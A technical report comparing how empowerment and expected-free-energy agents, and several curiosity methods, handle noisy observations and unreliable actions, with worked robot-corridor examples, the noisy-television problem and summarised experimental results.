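# How empowerment and expected free energy agents respond to noisy observations and unreliable actions

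## Agents, sensors, actuators and the places where noise enters

Empowerment and expected free energy are two objectives an artificial agent can use to choose actions when nobody supplies a reward. Researchers class both as forms of intrinsic motivation, in which an agent decides what is worth doing from its own model of the world. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions determine what the agent later senses. An agent that maximises it looks for situations in which it has many effective options. Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. An agent that minimises it tries to bring about the outcomes it prefers while reducing its uncertainty.

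Empowerment and expected free energy both depend on probabilities, so randomness affects both, though in different ways. Sensors can give wrong readings, and motors can fail to carry out the chosen action. Some events look random only because the agent has not yet learned the rule behind them, while others will stay random however long it watches. To compare the two objectives, we need one model that represents each of these sources of randomness separately.

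### The perception-action loop

At every step the world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The sensors then return an observation o′ with probability p(o′|s′). This is called a partially observable Markov decision process. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) run empowerment and expected free energy in one such model, along with a third objective that rewards an agent for keeping its future paths varied.

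For example, a small robot might move in a corridor with two cells, left and right. Its wheel slips on one command in five, and if it slips on a command to cross, the robot stays where it was. Its camera is foggy and reports the wrong cell one time in ten.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) defines such an agent's action as the signal sent to the motor and its observation as the signal returned by the sensor. Everything between the two belongs to the environment. The wheel's slips are therefore part of p(s′|s,a) and are called actuator noise, while the camera's errors are part of p(o|s) and are called observation noise. Actuator noise in this sense covers any randomness in how the state changes, including changes not caused by a motor, such as a door blowing shut.

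Since it cannot see the state, the agent carries a belief b(s), a probability for each state the world might be in. After an action and an observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o′|s′) · Σₛ p(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor in front weights each state by the probability of getting the sensor's reading in that state. Rescaling then makes the results add up to one. Suppose the robot is certain that it is in the left cell and orders a crossing. Before it looks, it gives the right cell a probability of 0.8. That probability rises to 0.97 if the camera then reports "right" and falls to 0.31 if it reports "left".

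### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Three quantities from information theory do most of the work in both objectives. With logarithms to base 2, all three come out in bits.

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and the reading from a camera that errs one time in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits when the true cell is known.

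Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is the same in both directions. If the robot is equally likely to be in either cell, one foggy picture provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the robot's location.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/p(x)], measures how far a distribution q departs from a reference p. The order matters, since a prediction of 80/20 departs from a 50/50 reference by 0.28 bits, while a prediction of 50/50 departs from an 80/20 reference by 0.32 bits. The divergence is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under q but zero probability under p. An unwanted outcome therefore needs a very small but nonzero probability in the reference. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote assigned a probability of one in a million to their agent running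 out of energy.

In the crossing example, the robot's belief has an entropy of 0.72 bits before the picture arrives. The report "right" cuts this to 0.18 bits, but the report "left" raises it to 0.89 because it contradicts what the robot expected. Weighted by how often each report occurs (74% and 26%), the entropy after looking averages 0.36 bits, so the picture reduces entropy by an average of 0.36 bits. This reduction is the mutual information between state and observation, also called the state information gain, I(s;o|π), where π is the policy, or the agent's course of action. A single observation can make an agent less certain, but the average entropy after observing is never higher than the entropy before.

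### Four sources of uncertainty

The robot cannot predict exactly what it will see next for four reasons: observation noise, actuator noise, ignorance of the current state, and ignorance of the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside p(o|s) and p(s′|s,a). Uncertainty due to noise is usually called aleatoric, or irreducible, and uncertainty due to ignorance is called epistemic, or reducible. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives sensor noise as its example of randomness that infinite data cannot reduce.

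Sensor noise and ignorance of the state are different things, even when both are present in the same picture. Suppose the robot with the foggy camera stands still, with no idea which cell it is in, and takes several pictures whose errors are independent. One picture makes it 90% confident of its cell, and a second that agrees raises its confidence to nearly 99%. The robot has become less uncertain about the state, but the next picture still has a one in ten chance of being wrong.

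Uncertainty about the state also returns after an agent has resolved it, because the world changes. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote place two food sources in a grid. In the simpler version of their world, a full source stays full with probability 0.8 at each step and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. An agent standing on a source sees for certain whether food is there. Once it walks away, its observations of that source are coin flips. If the source was full when the agent last saw it, the agent's confidence that it is full falls to 0.8, 0.68, 0.61 and so on toward 0.5. To keep this uncertainty low, the agent has to return to the source repeatedly.

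An agent can be uncertain about the outcome of an action because it doesn't know the parameters of its actuators. Suppose a robot is equally likely to have a good wheel, which never slips, or a bad one, which slips on 40% of commands, and it hasn't read the manual that lists which wheel it has. It predicts a 20% chance of slipping on the next command, the same as it would for a wheel it knew to slip 20% of the time. The entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases. When the wheel is unknown, however, only 0.49 of those bits are noise on average. The other 0.24 (figures are rounded) are ignorance, which the robot could remove by reading the manual or driving around. An agent that considers only the total uncertainty of its predictions can't distinguish the unknown wheel from the one known to slip 20% of the time.

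"Irreducible" usually means irreducible for a given model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is deterministic for anyone who tracks the motion finely enough and random for everyone else. It makes an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where in standard theory no richer model restores determinism. The noise a robot faces is mostly like the die's. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. Suppose a wheel slips on 80% of commands on wet floor and never on dry floor, and the floor is wet a quarter of the time. The overall slip rate is then one in five. Adding a moisture sensor lowers the average uncertainty about the next slip from 0.72 bits to 0.18, which no amount of driving without the sensor could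 do.

Even reducible uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, may not shrink with more of the same data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places to take samples. At the first, every result is a fair coin flip. At the second, a hidden bit fixes the result. One sample from the second place is enough to learn the bit, while even a million from the first reveal nothing about it. If a small share η of the samples comes from the second place, the number needed to learn the bit grows in proportion to 1/η. The robot is in this position if its manual explains a button that the robot never presses, because it can drive up and down the corridor for a year and learn nothing about the button.

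Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the way data are collected. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise makes the reducible share of uncertainty depend on the policy that acquires the data. For a classifier trained on a fixed dataset, this is mostly a warning about definitions. For an agent that gathers its own data, the objective determines where it goes to gather them. If the objective never sends the robot near the button, uncertainty that the robot could have resolved there remains permanently.

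### The two objectives

Empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions could carry to its sensors, starting from a given state:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O′ | s)

Here A is the action, O′ is the observation that follows, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions. In information theory, this maximum is called channel capacity. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that without noise it equals the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. With noise, it has to be calculated iteratively. The action may also be a sequence of moves, with the observation read at the end.

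Empowerment depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call empowerment objective when the probabilities are the true ones and subjective when they come from the agent's model, which may be wrong. Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows its current state. Suppose a switch that the robot cannot see reverses its steering half the time. If the robot knows the switch's position, its two commands have two distinct results and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it does not know, either command leads to either result with equal chance, and its empowerment is zero, as it would be if the steering were broken. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that an agent that cannot tell which state it is in never has more empowerment, on average, than one that can.

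Expected free energy is a cost, which the agent tries to make small. For a policy π it is

G(π) = D[ q(s′|π) ‖ p*(s′) ] + E[ H(o′|s′) ]

where q(s′|π) is the agent's prediction of the state the policy will bring about and p*(s′) describes the states it prefers. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, call the first term risk and the second ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between prediction and preference. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations once the state is given, and an agent lowers it by going where its sensors are informative; their example is switching on a light in the dark. Risk can also compare observations instead of states, which changes how noise affects it. When the parameters are unknown as well, a further term called novelty credits a policy for what it should teach the agent about them.

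Suppose the robot is in the left cell and places 90% of its preference on the right one. Crossing has a risk of 0.06 bits, because the predicted 80/20 split is close to the preferred 90/10. Staying has a risk of 3.32 bits. The camera is equally foggy in both cells, so each policy also has 0.47 bits of ambiguity, and the totals are 0.53 bits for crossing and 3.79 for staying. Active inference agents usually convert such scores into probabilities with a softmax rule, which gives exponentially more probability to lower scores. Under the simplest form of the rule, this robot crosses about nine times in ten.

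### Scoring policies and scoring states

Expected free energy assigns a number to each thing the agent might do, whereas empowerment assigns one to each situation it might be in. The action distribution that maximizes the empowerment formula is used only to measure the channel, and Salge and colleagues stress that it differs from the distribution the agent acts on. Wilson and colleagues borrow Polani's example of a footballer with the ball, who has great potential control over where it goes next. This is true even in front of an open goal, where the preference for scoring leaves only one option.

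An agent that acts on empowerment has to work out which states score highly and then go to them. Biehl and colleagues make empowerment comparable with expected free energy by splitting the future into two stretches. The agent rates each sequence of actions in the first stretch by the empowerment it would have at the end, measured over a second stretch that it need never carry out. An unreliable wheel can therefore lower the score of the places where it slips and also make the journey to better places uncertain.

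Calculating empowerment also requires a lot of computation. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate expected free energy for all states and beliefs together, by repeatedly updating each score from those of its successors. This method doesn't work for empowerment, so they calculate it separately for every combination of state and belief. With five actions and a horizon of five steps, each calculation covers 3,125 action sequences. They do not attempt a ten-step horizon, which would require nearly ten million.

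When observations and actions are reliable, the two objectives can lead to the same behavior. Wilson and colleagues use a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. Entering either arm traps the agent there, and a cue at the base reveals which arm is which. At the start, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit, because the two arms look the same to it and it effectively has two options. In a trap, its empowerment is zero. After the agent visits the cue, all three actions have distinct, predictable results, and empowerment reaches log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent that minimizes expected free energy also goes to the cue, because the cue provides 1 bit of information about the hidden state. Wilson and colleagues take this as support for the general hypothesis that exploring to reduce uncertainty raises empowerment.

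However, this is only one maze, and its cue is always accurate, the agent's actions always have their intended effect, and the agent can resolve all its initial uncertainty in a single step. Hou and colleagues consider worlds that contain something like a television showing static, which is endlessly surprising but offers nothing to learn. Which objectives draw an agent towards such irreducible randomness, which have no effect either way, and which steer the agent away?

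## The noisy television and curiosity driven by prediction error

The simplest kind of curious agent uses a model to predict its next observation, and its reward is the size of its prediction error. It has neither the preferences of expected free energy nor empowerment's measure of control. Errors are usually large where the agent has little experience, so pursuing them should take it to unfamiliar places. As it learns about those places, the errors shrink and it moves on. In front of a television showing static, the errors don't shrink, so the agent has no reason to leave.

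### Why the reward for error never fades

Suppose the agent predicts that the brightness of a pixel will be m. The true average brightness is μ, and each reading o varies around it with variance σ². The expected squared error is

E[(o − m)²] = (μ − m)² + σ²

The first term is the model's own error, which goes to zero as the agent learns the average. The second is the variance of the noise, which stays the same no matter how good the model becomes.

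The robot's corridor now has a poster in the left cell and a television showing static in the right. The robot doesn't know how bright the poster is. Its uncertainty about the brightness has a variance of 1, and its camera adds noise with a variance of 0.01. It knows the average brightness of the static, but the brightness varies around that average with a variance of 1. The robot's reward is its squared prediction error, so before the first look it expects a reward of 1.01 from the poster and 1 from the television. After one look at the poster, the expected reward there falls to 0.02, while the expected reward from the television stays at 1 however many times the robot looks. A learning algorithm that favours well-rewarded actions will therefore send the robot to the right cell and keep it there. The robot then stops collecting data anywhere else, so its model of the rest of the world stops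 improving.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors in 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the difficulty with random environments soon emerged. Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, which was to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, still presents this "learning progress" as the refinement that dealt with the noisy television.

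The noisy television was already a common thought experiment when *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it in simulation. The study first trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. In 75% of the Atari games, one version of the agent scored more points than an agent acting at random, although it never saw the score. None of the games showed the television problem, so the researchers designed a test for it in a 3D maze with nine rooms and a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained only on this reward never found it, but with a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though agents that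 trained for long enough sometimes still learned to reach the goal reliably.

The trap can occur without true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its task or a hidden part of the state can have the same effect, because each leaves errors that the agent cannot remove.

### What a reward for information gain does instead

Information gain, called novelty in active inference, is the mutual information between an observation and the unknown parameters of the agent's model, given everything the agent has seen so far. Static has zero information gain if the agent already knows its statistics.

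A less extreme case shows how the two rewards part. Suppose the robot is learning the average of a quantity that it can only observe with noise. Its belief about the average is Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with a variance of 1, and the noise in each reading is also Gaussian with a variance of 1. After n readings, Bayes' rule gives its belief a variance of 1/(n + 1). The information gain of a reading is half the logarithm of the ratio between the variance before it and the variance after it, so for the nth reading it is

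½ ln[(n + 1)/n]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

| Reading | Expected squared error | Expected surprisal (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| 2nd | 1.50 | 1.62 | 0.20 |
| 3rd | 1.33 | 1.56 | 0.14 |
| 10th | 1.10 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 100th | 1.01 | 1.42 | 0.005 |

By the hundredth reading there is almost nothing left to learn, yet the expected squared error has only halved and can never fall below 1. The squared errors over the hundred readings add up to about 105, of which 5 comes from the robot's ignorance and 100 from noise. The information gains add up to 2.31 nats. A single look at the poster provides as much information as all hundred noisy readings, because its noise variance is a hundredth of theirs. An agent that follows information gain would therefore look at the poster first. It might keep watching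 the noisy quantity if nothing else were available, because the gain never reaches zero, but it would leave as soon as it could learn more elsewhere.

The middle column shows surprisal, another common version of the error reward. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that for an ideal Bayesian predictor, expected surprisal equals the information gain plus the entropy that would remain if the parameters were known. In the table, that remaining entropy is the entropy of the noise, 1.42 nats, so subtracting 1.42 from each surprisal leaves the information gain.

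They also trained agents on surprisal to see how much this extra term matters. In one task, the agent chose where on a square to measure an unknown function, and measurements were noisier on some tiles of a checkerboard pattern than on others. The surprisal agent's reward rose during training while its data became less and less useful for estimating the function. It ended up significantly worse than an agent that chose its measurements at random. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, surprisal was close to optimal when feedback was accurate. Elmoznino and colleagues then picked one color per game and, before scoring each guess, replaced any instance of that color with a random one. Surprisal now did worse than random guessing, while two rewards based on learning progress still worked well. The same reversal occurred in Alchemy, where the agent has to discover how potions transform stones.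 In each task, the agent could choose between noisy and clean sources of data, and surprisal led it to the noisy ones.

### Televisions with and without a remote control

A television may already be on when the agent finds it, which Hou and colleagues call state noise, or the agent may switch it on, which they call action-triggered noise. An agent can escape state noise by walking away. Action-triggered noise is harder to escape because the agent can produce it wherever it goes.

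Inverse dynamics features are a sensible remedy for noise that the agent doesn't control, but they can fail when its actions cause the noise. These features keep only the information that helps a network infer which action the agent took between two successive observations. Static on a distant wall doesn't help identify the action, so the features leave it out and the agent earns no reward for failing to predict it. But if the agent has a remote control, a sudden change of picture is excellent evidence that it pressed the button. The features therefore have to register the change, and the new picture remains unpredictable. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) likewise reports that these features can filter out random noise but may fail when the noise depends on the action.

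Hou and colleagues measured how noise affects exploration in MountainCar, a control task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They gave the agent an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. To measure exploration, they divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 bins. An agent using inverse dynamics features visited 90.9% of the bins without the extra control and 12.8% with it, the largest drop among the seven methods they tested.

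Random network distillation (RND) changes what the agent has to predict. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave the agent two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output for each observation. The agent's reward is the second network's error. The paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available model. RND removes the second and third, because the answer is a fixed function of the observation and the learner can have the same architecture as the network it imitates. Agents with no other reward found more than half the rooms in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which ordinary reinforcement learning had made little progress.

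But randomness can still enter through the observation. RND rewards the agent for the second network's error on unfamiliar inputs, and each new pattern of static is an input that network has never seen. Whether noise attracts an RND agent therefore depends on which inputs the designer gives the networks.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, tested RND in an 11-by-11 maze of four rooms. The agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. In one of the other rooms, an extra coordinate served as the "television", taking a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step. The RND agent used PPO, a standard algorithm, to learn from a reward for reaching the goal plus the RND bonus. They compared it with single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), which is given the goal state but no rewards.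 SGCRL learns a representation of states and heads for those that resemble the goal. At first, nearly every state resembles the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, those places come to resemble it less, so the agent tries others.

PPO with RND spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as SGCRL, even after it had found the goal. The random coordinate expanded the maze from 121 grid cells to 371, of which PPO with RND visited 91% and SGCRL 36%. Only 96 of the 371 cells lie outside the noisy room, so PPO with RND must have visited at least 240 cells inside it, which differed mainly in a random number. High coverage is a bad sign here, although it was a good sign in the maze without noise, where SGCRL covered 90% and PPO with RND 82%.

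Task performance suffered much less. Success rates fell by about 11% for PPO with RND, from 90%, and by about 8% for SGCRL, from 98%. Unlike a purely curious agent, SGCRL has a goal, and a random coordinate does little to make a state look like that goal, so SGCRL doesn't need to estimate the noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Bastankhah and colleagues' view that goals are valuable than for how to build curiosity without goals.

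In this maze the random number is part of the state, so the noise is part of the transition distribution p(s′|s,a). In MountainCar, the noise affects only the observation. An agent rewarded for prediction error responds to both kinds of noise in the same way, whereas the ambiguity term of expected free energy measures only noise in the observation.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-TeC, a curiosity method that explores without a goal. C-TeC trains a pair of networks to match each state and action with a state that came later in the same run, distinguishing it from states in other runs. The reward is high when the match is poor, which sends the agent to places from which the future is hard to predict. Static that changes at every step doesn't help with the matching, so training doesn't encourage the networks to represent it. In a 256-by-256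 grid with a region of noisy-television states, C-TeC covered every state.

Mohamed and colleagues compared this only with the maximum possible coverage, so we don't know how badly another method would have done in the same grid. The protection also doesn't extend to randomness in the agent's own movement. With perfect representations, the reward includes the entropy of the agent's future states. A flickering screen need not affect the reward, because it doesn't change where the agent goes next, but a slippery floor that scatters the agent in random directions would still raise it.

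### Estimating the noise floor

Another way to deal with static is to keep the reward for error and subtract the part that is due to noise. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive such a reward by adding up how much each training step improves the model's predictions of everything the agent has observed so far. If later improvements count as much as earlier ones, nearly all the terms cancel in pairs. What remains for each observation is

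reward = error when observed − error after all training

The second term is the noise floor, which the agent doesn't know in advance. If the agent assumes it is zero, the reward is just the prediction error. One form of Schmidhuber's learning progress uses the error on the same observation after one training step in its place. Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, the critic, to predict this post-training error from the agent's location. The critic can average over many visits and similar places, and it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is easier than predicting it.

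They tested these rewards in a 30×30 grid. In the left half, each cell always displays the same picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the right half, every visit produces a new random picture. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps, 30% of them random. All versions of the agent use the same predictive model and differ only in their reward. The score is the model's average error on the left half, where predicting grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

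| Reward | Final error on learnable half | Share of late steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND applied to the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND applied to the location | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

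The agent that pursued prediction error ended up predicting the learnable half no better than a constant guess of grey. RND did almost as badly when its input was the picture. With the location as input, it didn't get stuck on the noise, because locations repeat and pictures of static don't, but its reward didn't favour the learnable half. The critic's estimate for noisy cells was within 5% of the true noise floor after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the pictures in the learnable half.

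Random movement did well partly because the grid has no walls and the learnable half is right next to the start. It would do much worse against the other agents in a maze. Bhaskara and Wang say the bonus for rare cells failed because its agent wasted time among the static, but that agent spent a larger share of its late steps in the learnable half than the random one did and still learned far less. A version of their critic that stored a separate number for each cell reached an error of 1.91 with only 32% of its late steps in the learnable half, so time spent there is evidently not all that matters.

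Surprisingly, one-step learning progress, which was meant to solve the problem, did worse than no reward at all. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to a single observation giving a very unreliable estimate of the noise floor. A learner also systematically overstates its progress if it measures it on the reading it has just learned from. Suppose a learner moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each new reading of static with a variance of 1. Its squared error on that reading falls by 0.2 on average, and this continues forever, even though it would find no average improvement on a fresh reading. An ideal Bayesian learner has the same bias at first but moves less with each reading, so the bias disappears over time. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for such a learner, progress measured on the same observation overstates information gain by an amount that shrinks to zero, provided that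 each result depends only on the action and the unknown parameters. This guarantee does not extend to a neural network that keeps learning at a constant rate.

Learning progress monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, avoids this by measuring progress on observations that the model hasn't yet trained on. It periodically updates the model that predicts observations, and another network learns to predict the size of the previous version's error in each situation. The reward is this predicted error minus the current version's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. Both versions predict static equally badly, so its reward averages zero. Learnable observations produce a positive reward while the model is improving.

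In their simplest test, one handwritten digit always led to the same image and another led to a random digit. Their method's rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, which subtracts a predicted noise variance from the squared error, took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the random transition a higher reward. A method that rewards observations for differing from earlier ones never stopped giving the random digits higher rewards.

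Hou and colleagues also used a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 possible states. In one version a wall displayed random pixels, and in another, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning progress monitoring explored the most in both, visiting 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. In the maze without noise, another method did slightly better than learning progress monitoring, visiting 1,276 states. In MountainCar, the coverage of learning progress monitoring fell from 76.5% to 67.0% when the agent could trigger noise, the smallest drop of any method. An ensemble, which trains several models and rewards the agent for going where they disagree, had the second-highest coverage with noise, falling from 91.2% to 61.0%. With five runs each and a standard deviation of almost 15 points for learning progress monitoring, the difference between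 67% and 61% may be due to chance. The ensemble's lead without noise is clearer, which suggests that methods robust to noise explore somewhat less when there is none.

### The difficulty of measuring information gain

Information gain ignores static by definition, but computing it requires a probability distribution over all the models that could be true, updated after every observation. For the average of a Gaussian, this takes one line of arithmetic. A neural network, however, normally holds a single setting of its weights, perhaps millions of numbers, and no distribution over the alternatives. Researchers have used Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, and Bayesian neural networks, which are distributions over weights. Hou and colleagues describe both as computationally demanding and hard to scale to visual tasks such as Atari games. An ensemble of networks is a rough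 substitute. Its members should eventually all predict the same average for static and stop disagreeing, but the agent has to train and run every one of them.

Learning progress monitoring needs less computation. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from one observation to the next, its reward is provably at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and under a further technical condition the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish this, because the reward could exceed the bound by more in one place than in another and so rank the two places in the wrong order.

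Elmoznino and colleagues study sequence models that learn from the observations in their input without changing their weights, as large language models can. Such a model predicts quickly but doesn't output its beliefs about the parameters. They prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of its predictions can equal the expected information gain in every environment, so a gap of this kind is unavoidable in some environments. Their best alternative rewards an observation for how much it improves the prediction of all later ones. This works well when each result depends only on the action and the unknown parameters, as in Mastermind, where the reward approaches the true information gain as the sequence gets longer.

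When the world's state carries over from one step to the next, the same reward has a bias that longer sequences don't remove. An observation can help predict the next one just because the state persists, without revealing anything about the world's rules. Suppose a television picks one of eight channels at random, shows it for two steps and then picks again, and the agent already knows this. The first view of a channel makes the second fully predictable, which removes 3 bits of surprise. The agent has nothing left to learn about the television, yet it receives an average reward of 1.5 bits per step for as long as it watches.

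## Noisy observations and the ambiguity term of expected free energy

The curious agents above had to learn from experience which observations were noise. An agent that minimizes expected free energy already has a model of its sensors, p(o|s), which gives the noise to expect in each state. The ambiguity term penalizes that noise. Some of these agents turn away from a television showing static before they have watched any, while others are indifferent to it, depending on whether their preferences concern the state they are in or what they observe.

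### Two readings of one quantity

Suppose the agent has preferences over observations. Its risk is then the divergence between the observations it predicts and those it prefers, and its expected free energy is

G_O(π) = D[ q(o|π) ‖ p*(o) ] + E[ H(o|s) ]

where o and s are the observation and the state that follow the action. By the definition of divergence, the risk has two parts:

D[ q(o|π) ‖ p*(o) ] = −H(o|π) − E[ log p*(o) ]

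The first part contains the predictive entropy, H(o|π), which is the agent's total uncertainty about its next observation. Putting this back into the formula and grouping the two entropies gives

G_O(π) = −( H(o|π) − E[ H(o|s) ] ) − E[ log p*(o) ]

The bracket is the state information gain, so

G_O(π) = −I(s;o|π) − E[ log p*(o) ]

Risk plus ambiguity therefore equals the negative of the sum of the state information gain and the expected log preference. The only assumption is that the policy affects observations solely by changing the state.

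The two ways of computing expected free energy give the same result for the robot with the foggy camera. The robot is in the left cell and about to attempt a crossing. It prefers that its camera report "right" 90% of the time, and it predicts that report with a probability of 74%. The risk is 0.15 bits and the ambiguity is 0.47 bits, so the expected free energy is 0.62 bits. Subtracting the expected information gain, 0.36 bits, from the negative expected log preference, 0.98 bits, also gives 0.62 bits.

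*Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, which reverses the sign of expected free energy and maximizes the result, points out that the predictive entropy appears in both the information gain and the divergence from preferred outcomes. Exploration and exploitation therefore overlap, and an agent that simply added these two terms would count the entropy twice. The overlap also explains how noise can carry no penalty. Noise raises the ambiguity, but it also raises the predictive entropy, which lowers the risk. If the ambiguity and the entropy rise by the same amount, the effects cancel.

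### Preferences over outcomes and preferences over states

The formula for expected free energy at the start of this report compares states instead:

G_S(π) = D[ q(s|π) ‖ p*(s) ] + E[ H(o|s) ]

The ambiguity is unchanged, but the risk no longer contains the predictive entropy of the observations, so nothing in the risk offsets the noise.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, worked out how the two versions are related. They assume that the preferences match, meaning that p*(o) is the distribution of observations the agent would get if its states followed p*(s). Then

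G_S(π) − G_O(π) = E[ D[ q(s|o,π) ‖ p*(s|o) ] ]

The right-hand side is the average divergence between two beliefs about the state after each possible observation, one starting from the agent's predictions and the other from its preferences. This average can't be negative, so the state-based version is never smaller than the outcome-based one. If the robot wants to be in the right cell 90% of the time, the matching preference is that the camera reports "right" 82% of the time. Crossing then scores 0.53 bits in the state-based version and 0.50 bits in the outcome-based one.

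A preference over readings doesn't always have a matching preference over states. Champion and colleagues describe a sensor that identifies one of two states correctly 60% of the time, and an agent that wants one of the two readings 80% of the time. Solving for the matching preference over states gives 2 and −1, which aren't valid probabilities. Even an agent that was always in the state that usually produces the desired reading would get that reading only 60% of the time. In general, if a sensor with two readings errs at a rate ε, the preferred frequency of a reading has to lie between ε and 1 − ε. For our robot's camera, that range is 10% to 90%. As the noise increases, the range shrinks toward 50%.

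The two versions coincide when each state produces its own distinct observation without error. Champion and colleagues discuss a derivation by Friston and others in which all the usual formulations agree. Its key condition is that random fluctuations are vanishingly small, which also makes the ambiguity term redundant. The choice between the versions matters most when observations are noisy, which is also when the ambiguity term has an effect.

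There are arguments for both versions. The state-based version can be derived from the assumption that the agent will reach the states it prefers. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) also derives it from physical assumptions about how large organisms interact with their surroundings. Champion and colleagues found no such justification for the outcome-based version, but it is the one that equals information gain plus expected preference, which is how many papers explain why these agents explore. It is also easier to use when a neural network learns the states, because it is hard to specify preferences over states whose meaning nobody knows. Both versions give workable planners, but results from one don't automatically carry over to the other, so a paper that reports "expected free energy" needs to make clear which it used.

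### A television and a wall

Suppose an agent can look at a television or at a wall. The television shows one of four pictures, A to D, each with probability 1/4. The wall always shows picture A. The two states are facing the television and facing the wall, and the agent knows these probabilities and which state each action leads to. The television is pure observation noise, with an ambiguity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while the wall has no ambiguity.

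If the agent has no preference among the pictures, p*(o) is 1/4 for each. The television's predicted pictures match this distribution, so its risk is zero and its total is its 2 bits of ambiguity. The wall has no ambiguity, but its single picture departs from the flat preference by 2 bits, so its total is also 2 bits. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, and under the softmax rule it watches the television half the time. The second reading gives the same result more directly, because neither the television nor the wall provides information about the state, which the agent already knows, and the agent prefers no picture over another.

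If the agent instead has flat preferences over the two states, each choice has a risk of 1 bit, because the agent will certainly be in one state while its preferences give each state a probability of one half. The television's ambiguity adds 2 bits, so its expected free energy is 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the wall. The softmax rule turns this 2-bit difference into odds of four to one in favor of the wall, so the agent looks at the television one time in five.

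An agent with strong preferences over pictures behaves in yet another way. The agent in the last two rows of the table puts 97% of its preference on one picture and 1% on each of the others.

| Preferences | Television: risk + ambiguity | Wall: risk + ambiguity | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over pictures | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Neither |
| Flat over states | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Wall |
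| 97% on picture A | 2.99 + 2 = 4.99 | 0.04 + 0 = 0.04 | Wall |
| 97% on picture B | 2.99 + 2 = 4.99 | 6.64 + 0 = 6.64 | Television |

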